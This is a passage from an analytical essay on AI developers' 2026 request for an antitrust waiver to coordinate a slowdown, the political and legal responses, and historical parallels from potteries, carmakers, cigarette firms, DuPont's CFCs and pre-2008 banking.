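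Neither the speed limit nor the power to block models has come close to becoming law, so Anthropic hasn't had to choose between its proposals and its interests. Congress could force that choice by offering a compromise with federal audits, a broad ban on state AI laws and no speed limit. Anthropic already does most of what the audits would require, and the ban would protect it from stricter state laws. If the company spent money fighting that compromise, it would be hard to argue that it wants regulation only to hold back competitors.

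## The request for an antitrust waiver

Until Congress limits how fast companies may develop AI, those that want to slow down together have to agree among themselves to do so. American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. If it does, one version of the claim that developers can't slow down is true, because they can't lawfully agree to do it together.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning judges condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could count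 as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

An example with invented figures shows why judges distrust such agreements. Two AI companies each take in $50 billion a year, and a new model costs $20 billion to train. If only one of them trains a new model, it takes $25 billion of sales from the other. The table shows what one company has left after any training costs.

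| | Rival skips the new model | Rival trains it |
|---|---|---|
| **Skip it** | $50bn | $25bn |
| **Train it** | $55bn | $30bn |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies train and keep $30 billion each, although they would have $50 billion each if neither trained. Yet nothing in the example is dangerous. If the companies agreed to skip the new model, their customers would go on paying the same price for an older one. Antitrust law is meant to keep companies in this kind of dilemma because their customers benefit from it. So a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down because that would save it the cost of competing, not because it fears AI.

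Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But developers could not count on that.

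Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Suppose a joint slowdown made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 50 million people for a year. Subscribers would lose $1.2 billion, and the companies would owe them $3.6 billion, about what Anthropic takes in every three weeks. A company that believed AI might kill everyone could hardly argue that this was too much to risk. But antitrust law is a better excuse for not slowing down than lost revenue, because we don't usually want companies to decide for themselves which laws are worth breaking.

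### Which cooperation is probably lawful

Developers can cooperate in many ways without limiting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, reporting incidents to each other, exchanging alignment methods, sharing computing power for safety work and setting technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise, and six companies, including Google and Meta, share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The main legal risk is that participants start exchanging prices or product plans.

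A joint pause is a harder case. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. The legal risk depends on who promises what to whom.

| Version of the pause | Legal risk |
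|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer has its own contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still holds back its rivals |
| Developers promise each other to pause | Highest, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A statute orders them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

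Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause easier to trust, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Antitrust law therefore discourages the kind of private pause that companies are most likely to keep.

Antitrust law also complicates one of the best tests of whether a developer is trapped, which is whether it offers to stop if its rivals stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has brought cases against companies merely for inviting a competitor to collude. A trapped company might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, so silence is weaker evidence that a company isn't trapped.

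### Washington's answer

Amodei asked for the waiver on 12 September, in the essay that set out the three-step plan. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted a narrow waiver, so that competitors could discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating legal problems. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Felstead notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That counts a little against the suspicion that the company became interested in antitrust only once it had a lead to protect.

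Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Two days later Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. So antitrust law had not stopped the three companies from cooperating, though it could still have stopped them from agreeing on a slower pace.

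President Trump rejected the whole idea. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that Trump first said pacing would hand China an advantage, and on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The only guardrail AI needed, Trump added, was a strong and smart president. (Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord with leading AI companies, but the Accord doesn't limit anyone's pace.)

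David Sacks replied that companies could slow down voluntarily but would get no antitrust exemption. He is right about the law, and his reply makes it harder for a company to blame the government for not slowing down on its own. But it doesn't help a developer that wants to slow down but would fall behind its rivals if it did so alone.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time. But the two requests are compatible. A company that wanted a slowdown could ask for a law and, since laws take time, for permission to coordinate in the meantime. A would-be cartel would also want that permission, but it would have less reason to want a regulator who could set the terms. Ferguson's suspicion would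 be fairer if a company asked for strict limits in public and then lobbied against them once it had its exemption.

The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The charge is reasonable if an exemption would let the four or five largest developers set rules for everyone else, but much less convincing if it would only let them slow themselves down, because smaller rivals would then have time to catch up.

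Some senators were more sympathetic. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July to exempt AI developers that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had enacted neither measure when Amodei made the request. In any case, an exemption for sharing information about threats would not let companies agree to train their models more slowly.

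A friendly administration could promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, so a full exemption would have to come from Congress. Neither would apply abroad, and Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

### The consumers' suit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies harmed paying subscribers by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

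The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. According to Stan, the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and the engineers' case may make that claim unnecessary.

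The suit has two weaknesses. The Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, and companies can agree in public that the industry should slow down without agreeing to do it. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is the plaintiffs' best evidence, but that work could have been lawful. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only two weeks before they sued, so the companies can argue that nobody had slowed down. That would be a good defence, but it would embarrass companies that want credit for restraint.

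The case is less than three months old, and antitrust class actions usually take years. If it survives the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about pacing, which would help show whether executives talk about the race the same way in private as in public.

The suit also gives some support to the companies' complaint about the law. Amodei said competitors needed protection to discuss safety, and within a week the companies faced a lawsuit over statements that included that request. Even if they win, their lawyers will be more cautious about future meetings.

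### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

A developer that can't slow down on its own needs permission to coordinate with competitors, and so does a company that wants to form a cartel. We can therefore infer almost nothing about motive from the request alone, but we could learn a lot from its terms.

| Term | What a safety agreement needs | What a cartel would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named dangers and particular kinds of training | "Responsible development" in general |
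| Records | Public minutes, apart from security details | Private talks |
| Government | An official in the room who can end the talks | Permission without supervision |
| End date | A fixed date, with renewal only after a review | None |
| Prices, customers and product plans | Nobody may discuss them | No clear ban |
| Money saved on training | Goes to safety work | Goes to shareholders |

The row about money is useful because it removes the companies' gain in the earlier example. If each company had to put the $20 billion it saved into safety, it would have $30 billion left, the same as in the race. Only a company that cared about the danger, or wanted to look as though it did, would still want the agreement.

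Amodei's request was suitably narrow, since it covered safety conversations and not business in general. It was weaker on supervision. Stan reports that Amodei thought government mediation would help, but the waiver would have let companies talk without any official present. Amodei may have wanted to make the request easy for a reluctant administration to grant. Still, a company unable to slow down would lose little by accepting an official at the talks, so it would do better to offer this.

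It is also not entirely clear how broad a waiver the companies want. Amodei called the waiver narrow, while Law360 describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. These may be different requests. But Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of AI progress, and companies can't set those with only permission to talk. Either the waiver would have to be broader or a government would have to impose the limits. The companies could resolve this by publishing the text they want Congress to pass.

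In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They nevertheless propose an interim structure for safety talks, until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The companies' request ties such talks to an exemption, but one can want rivals to discuss safety without wanting to suspend the law that protects their customers.

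Antitrust specialists mostly take a similar view. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published a collection of experts' answers, *AI & Antitrust*, on 17 November 2026. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Tobacco companies once made a request much like Amodei's. Another expert thought that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the answer was regulation.

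The experts disagreed about whether antitrust law could allow a real slowdown. One was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that the engineers' case arguably bars agencies and courts from trading competition for safety, and feared that allowing this trade would lead to many other excuses. If the second expert is right, guidance can protect joint testing and shared standards but can do little to protect an agreement to slow down.

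Several of the experts suggested a business review letter. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to object. The letter would not stop private lawsuits. But the company would have to write down its terms, so asking for a letter would be better evidence of good intentions than asking for a waiver in an essay. The agencies could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in 2024. They have opened a public inquiry into doing so, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work on AI.

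### What developers can do without a waiver

Each developer can do a good deal on its own.

| Step | What the leading companies had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones; OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Publish conditions that would trigger a delay | Anthropic's policy has some that depend on its rivals, but Anthropic judges whether they apply |
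| Let outsiders check | Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators |
| Ask for a law that limits pace | Anthropic outlined one; OpenAI has backed audits and called in general terms for coordination that could include slowing down |

Separate pledges are the biggest missed opportunity. If Google and OpenAI each independently copied Anthropic's 14-day wait, the industry would have a short common delay without any agreement. A company that wanted to minimize its antitrust risk could tie its pledge to its own test results, for example by promising to stop training for 30 days if a model failed a particular test, whatever its rivals did. A developer trapped by competition might be unable to delay for long, but these companies managed short delays in 2026.

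Developers had this freedom long before anyone asked for a waiver. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, Felstead recalls, but no lab paused. Musk signed the letter and announced the founding of xAI a few months later. Felstead argues that no lab paused because none could trust the others to follow. That is a fair explanation, but it means fear of rivals was enough to keep the labs racing, regardless of antitrust law.

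Companies also don't need a waiver to lobby together for a law, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust suits even when the law would reduce competition. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really want a slower pace, they could publish one draft bill that limits all of them and send it to Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump could veto the bill.

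## Earlier industries that pleaded competition

Before AI developers, other businesses said that competition kept them from acting differently, and some asked for a rule that would bind everyone. Pottery owners, carmakers, cigarette companies, a chemical manufacturer and a bank faced similar questions, and we know how each case turned out. For each, we can ask what competition supposedly forced the businesses to do, whether they sought or resisted a common rule, what happened once a rule came, and what their records later showed.

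### Factory hours

In 1837 a British cotton mill that employed anyone under 18 could run for an average of eleven and a half hours a day. Nassau Senior, professor of political economy at Oxford, argued against shortening the working day. The Peel Web's *Hours of Work* reprints his claim that a mill owner made the whole net profit in the last hour.

Senior imagined a manufacturer with £100,000 of capital and yearly sales of £115,000, or £10,000 for each hour of the working day. The first £100,000 replaced the capital, another £5,000 covered wear on the machinery, and the remaining £10,000 was profit. On these figures, cutting one hour from the working day would eliminate the profit. The Spectator set out the argument that June.

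DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this a famous blunder. An owner who closes an hour early also buys less cotton. Suppose a mill sells £115 of yarn a day, of which £60 pays for cotton, £45 pays for everything else, and £10 is profit. Closing an hour early loses £10 of sales but saves about £5.20 of cotton, so the mill keeps about half its profit even if no other cost falls and the better-rested workers are no faster.

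Marx claimed, in a chapter available on Bibliomania, that Senior had learned his argument from Manchester manufacturers. Marx was a hostile critic, but Senior's own *Letters on the Factory Act* include a conversation with a mill owner, Edmund Ashworth. If Senior got his information only from manufacturers, he could easily have made an honest mistake in their favour.

Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing. By 1864 former opponents of the Factory Acts were admitting in the House of Commons that they had been wrong. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Bill 55 second reading*, the carpet manufacturer Francis Crossley said he had greatly feared the first of these laws but could now vouch for its good effects.

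The MPs were debating whether to extend the Acts to the potteries, and in this case employers had asked for help. In a memorial that an official commission published in 1863, Staffordshire pottery owners told the government that working from a young age stunted children's growth, damaged their health and kept them ignorant. The owners regretted this but said they could not prevent it by agreement among themselves, because only some firms would join. They wanted a commission to work out a remedy.

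The pottery owners' plea holds up well, though not completely. About 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the potteries, some of them for thirteen or fourteen hours a day. An owner who sent them home early while a neighbour didn't would have been at a disadvantage. But potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle already used machines for some of the children's work. Once a Week reported in 1863 the reasons owners gave for not turning the potters' wheels by steam. Only one of them, the small firms' claim that they couldn't afford it, has much to do with competition. Small and large firms both said the workmen would quit, and large firms added that their workrooms were unsuitable.

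The owners also disliked the bill when it was introduced. It let children start work at eight, but only for half the day, and required them to attend school. The owners wanted to ban work before the age of ten and allow longer hours after that. This looks more like a disagreement about details than a bad-faith attempt to back out, because their alternative would have stopped them from employing their youngest workers at all.

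Parliament applied the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864. In a passage Marx quotes in *Capital*, factory inspectors reported the following year that owners had introduced better drying stoves, earthenware cost no more to make, and exports had risen. The end of the American Civil War probably helped exports, but the law hadn't ruined the trade.

### Car pollution controls

In 1969 the Justice Department accused competing American carmakers of working together to delay pollution controls. TIME's *Autos* describes the civil suit, which alleged that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association had hindered the controls since 1953. One device, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine, cost buyers $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all their cars starting with the 1963 models, but the government said they could have done so a year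 earlier and had agreed to wait. It also said executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The carmakers did so after outside companies developed similar equipment.

The companies had signed an agreement in 1955 to share patents and technical data. The agreement barred each company from announcing a new pollution device without the others' consent, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973).

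In public, carmakers mostly cited technical obstacles, but they could fairly have pleaded competition. A driver gains little from a cleaner exhaust, because everyone breathes the same air, so a company that fitted expensive devices alone might have lost sales. But if competition had stopped the companies from fitting the devices, they wouldn't have needed an agreement about it. A veto over announcements makes most sense if they feared that one of them would go first and that the public would then expect the same from the rest. On this reading, competition pushed the companies towards fitting the devices, and the agreement relieved that pressure.

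The government never proved its case. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months before the suit without indicting anyone. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work on pollution that officials had asked for. The companies settled in the autumn of 1969. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, the judge noted that they would not have settled if they had had to admit liability.

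Nader writes in *Smelly Business* that the Johnson administration had decided against criminal charges. In 1971 a congressman released a secret Justice Department memo that had recommended them, so some government lawyers thought the evidence was strong. The memo appears in the document index of Care for Crash Victims' *1970s polution control efforts*. But when cities and states later sued to make the companies fit devices to older cars, the cities and states conceded that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay, and said the carmakers had been "competing like crazy" since the settlement. The judge dismissed their claims because antitrust law protects competition, not clean air.

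A revised version of the settlement, the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing pollution equipment but let them do lawful joint research on it. An agreement among AI developers to train more slowly would also be an agreement to delay, like those the court barred, but for the opposite purpose.

A binding rule achieved more than the settlement did. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants, and by the 1975 models most new American cars had catalytic converters, though the industry won several extensions first. A news report filed with Duval's White House memo *Auto Emissions* (1975) describes a congressional subcommittee rejecting attempts to give carmakers still more time.

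Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, study three German carmakers that colluded to make their emission controls less effective. They estimate that the extra pollution left society between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion worse off. Breaking the rules together lowered the penalties each company could expect, which gave each a reason to collude.

### Cigarette advertising

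In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that America's nine cigarette manufacturers would stop advertising on television and radio. They asked for protection from antitrust law because they feared that broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from the advertisements, might sue them for colluding. TIME's *Tobacco* called the offer "a nearly unconditional surrender". The episode is the closest precedent for the AI companies' request for a waiver in 2026.

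The cigarette companies really were trapped by competition. Since 1967 federal regulators had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to broadcast antismoking messages too, about one for every four commercials, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Stations often had to air them free. Dissenting in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, a 1971 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Skelly Wright explained that no company could stop advertising without losing ground to its rivals, yet the commercials led to antismoking messages that drove customers away from all of them.

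Suppose, using invented figures, that four commercials win a company 1,000 smokers from its rivals, and the message they trigger persuades 1,200 people to quit. If the company has a quarter of the market, only 300 of those who quit were its own customers. It gains a net 700 customers, while the industry loses 1,200. Every company therefore keeps advertising, although all of them would be better off if they stopped together.

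But the offer to stop broadcast advertising would benefit the companies and not necessarily anyone else. Wright estimated that it would save them about $250 million in advertising and remove most of the anti-smoking messages. The offer was also less generous than it looked, because the FCC had already proposed, in *In the Matter of Amendment of Part*, to ban the commercials. According to Mother Jones, Cullman also thought the move would protect existing brands from competition, since a new brand could hardly establish itself without television.

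Congress chose a ban over an antitrust exemption, and the ban took effect in January 1971. The same law delayed action by the FTC and stopped states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation* describes a similar bargain in 1965, when the companies accepted warning labels in exchange for protection from local advertising rules and a defence in court.

Qi, in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, finds that the cigarette industry's advertising spending fell sharply after the ban on television and radio advertising but passed its old level within five years, as companies moved their money into print and other media. The ban probably still weakened competition between them. Eckard (1991) reaches that conclusion in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that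 smokers became more likely to stick with their brand. Researchers disagree about whether profits rose.

Wright blamed the ban for a recovery in smoking. Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 528.9 billion in 1969 and 536.4 billion in 1970. But Wright misdated the end of the commercials by a year. The commercials and the anti-smoking messages both ran throughout 1970, so the ban can't explain that year's rise. The studies reviewed in *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* found that the ban had no significant effect on total demand. But in *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) expected a broader European ban to reduce tobacco use by about 6.9%. They also thought a large anti-smoking campaign could reduce American use by about 2%, so the free messages were worth keeping.

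Internal papers support the suspicion that the industry was bargaining. *Inhaling Democracy* cites a 1969 British American Tobacco memo about a meeting in Hamburg, where the chairman of the West German industry's research institute said manufacturers would give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great. Even without such papers, TIME suggested within days of Cullman's offer that the prospect of getting rid of the anti-smoking messages had encouraged it. When cigarette companies wanted another antitrust exemption in the late 1990s, as part of a legal settlement, the FTC told Congress that they hadn't shown that they needed one.

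### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but said no such evidence existed. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When the government considered further limits in 1980, producers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose them. They argued that limits in one country would shift business to foreign competitors and do little for the ozone layer.

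This was a respectable argument, since CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. It also implied that limits should be international, and in September 1986 DuPont and the alliance came out in favour of such limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Yet in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, days after a scientific panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

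New evidence explains DuPont's March 1988 decision well, because the company reversed itself so soon after the report. It explains the 1986 move less well, because researchers were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had announced in 1985.

DuPont largely shelved its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Competition did constrain companies here, since any company that switched alone would have had to sell a more expensive product than its rivals.

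James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont also saw a chance to profit, because its research laboratories gave it good prospects in a market for new chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected American companies of having substitutes ready. The shelved research is evidence against a secret stockpile, but DuPont could still have hoped to get ahead later. It also had a more defensive reason to prefer a treaty. A lawsuit had put the US Environmental Protection Agency under a deadline to decide whether to regulate CFCs, and a law that bound only American producers would have been worse for DuPont than a treaty that also bound its foreign rivals.

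These motives are compatible, and the treaty worked regardless of how much each one mattered. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The Protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries that hadn't joined, so they couldn't easily profit by staying out. Limits on supply raised CFC prices, so Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, which took back some of the producers' windfall. However, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so giving them up was much easier for DuPont than slowing down would be for a company that sells only AI.

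### Banking before 2008

In July 2007, Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about loans to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies and were getting very easy terms from the banks. Within weeks, credit markets began to seize up. Prince resigned that November, and a year later Citigroup needed a government rescue.

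In 2010 Prince explained the remark to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He said no bank could credibly withdraw from this lending on its own, because its bankers would leave and it would have no business to return to. There is some evidence that he had wanted a way out. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, writes in *On the Brink* (2010) that at a dinner in June 2007 Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. But asking committed Prince to nothing, and the commission found that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, much of it against regulation.

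Competition also explains only part of what happened to Citigroup. The bank wrote down a few billion dollars on buyout loans, but $18.1 billion on subprime mortgage investments in the last quarter of 2007 alone. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter there, told the commission that in 2006 he had found serious defects in about 60% of the mortgages the bank was buying from certain lenders and reselling, and that he had repeatedly warned his superiors. Rivals might have taken some of that business if Citigroup had been stricter, but they didn't force it to ignore its own underwriter. In 2010 Citigroup paid $75 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the size of its subprime holdings.

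Several banks held back from mortgage securities. Toronto-Dominion left much of the trade in complex financial products in 2005. Gillian Tett recounts in *Fool's Gold* (2009) that JPMorgan largely avoided keeping the kind of mortgage securities that sank its rivals, because its staff couldn't see how the returns justified the risk. It lost ground in the rankings but was strong enough to buy two failing competitors in 2008. Wells Fargo estimated that it lost two to four percentage points of market share between 2004 and 2006 by refusing certain risky mortgages. None of these banks was cautious in everything, and JPMorgan remained one of the biggest lenders for buyouts. So the claim that competition forced banks to take part was false for mortgages. It may have been true for buyout loans, where it's hard to find a large bank that stayed out.

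American regulators did not tell banks to limit the riskiest buyout loans until 2013. In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017), Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the New York Fed found that the most closely supervised banks cut back. Lenders outside the banking system then took up much of the business, partly with money borrowed from banks. So Prince was right that somebody else would make the loans, even with a rule in place. To remove the danger, the rule would have had to cover those lenders too.

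### What people could have known at the time

| Case | What firms said forced their hand | Did they want a common rule? | After a rule came | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potteries | Rivals would not join an agreement on child labour | Yes, though they disputed its terms | The trade did well | Senior's forecast of ruin for cotton was wrong |
| Cars | Mainly technology, not competition | No; they allegedly agreed to delay and later sought more time | Much cleaner cars, after extensions | Each company could block the others' announcements |
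| Cigarettes | Rivals' advertising | Yes, with antitrust protection | Spending recovered; little effect on smoking | German manufacturers discussed the same concession |
| CFCs | Foreign producers | No, then yes once it was international | CFC production nearly ended in industrial countries | DuPont had shelved work on substitutes |
| Banking | Rivals' lending and the loss of staff | Prince reportedly asked; the industry lobbied against rules | Part of the lending moved elsewhere | Citigroup's worst losses came from a business that others had avoided |

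A company that asks for a common rule is probably trapped by competition, but it doesn't necessarily have good intentions. The potters and the cigarette companies were both trapped, and both asked for a rule. Shorter hours helped the children, but the end of cigarette commercials also ended the most effective advertising against smoking. The cigarette companies would have passed the test of supporting a binding rule, so one also has to ask what else a company gains from the rule.

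Outsiders could often answer that question at the time. The cigarette companies' savings and the favours in the bill were public knowledge in 1969. The potters, by contrast, had described the harm in their own workshops and invited officials to investigate it, which a company looking for an excuse would rather avoid.

People could also have seen early on that some competitors were already doing what others called impossible. Potteries in other cities used machines, outside firms built exhaust controls while Detroit carmakers called them impossible, and some banks stayed out of the worst mortgage securities. One such example puts the burden of proof on those who say they can't follow, though it doesn't prove that everyone could. The absence of any example is weaker evidence, because no company would move first if competition really trapped them all.

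Other signs emerged only through investigations or with time. The public couldn't read the carmakers' agreement in the 1950s or Bowen's warnings in 2006. People in 1986 couldn't tell how much DuPont hoped to gain from substitutes, and historians still disagree about it. No one in 1837 could be sure that shorter hours would leave the mills profitable, although a careful reader could have found the flaw in Senior's calculations.

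Five cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't establish a general rule. Even a sign that was right in all five would have only weak support, because a sign that is right just 55% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of being right in five randomly chosen cases (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Nobody chose these cases at random, either. They are famous and well documented, and in each of them somebody eventually imposed a rule. Such a list is less likely to include an industry that a bad rule destroyed, or one that escaped regulation because its excuse worked.

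How visible the harm is also matters. Officials could examine sick children, smog, lung cancer and thinning ozone, and still took years to act in each case. Before 2007 most regulators saw no comparable harm in the banks' lending, and they did little to restrain it until after the crash.
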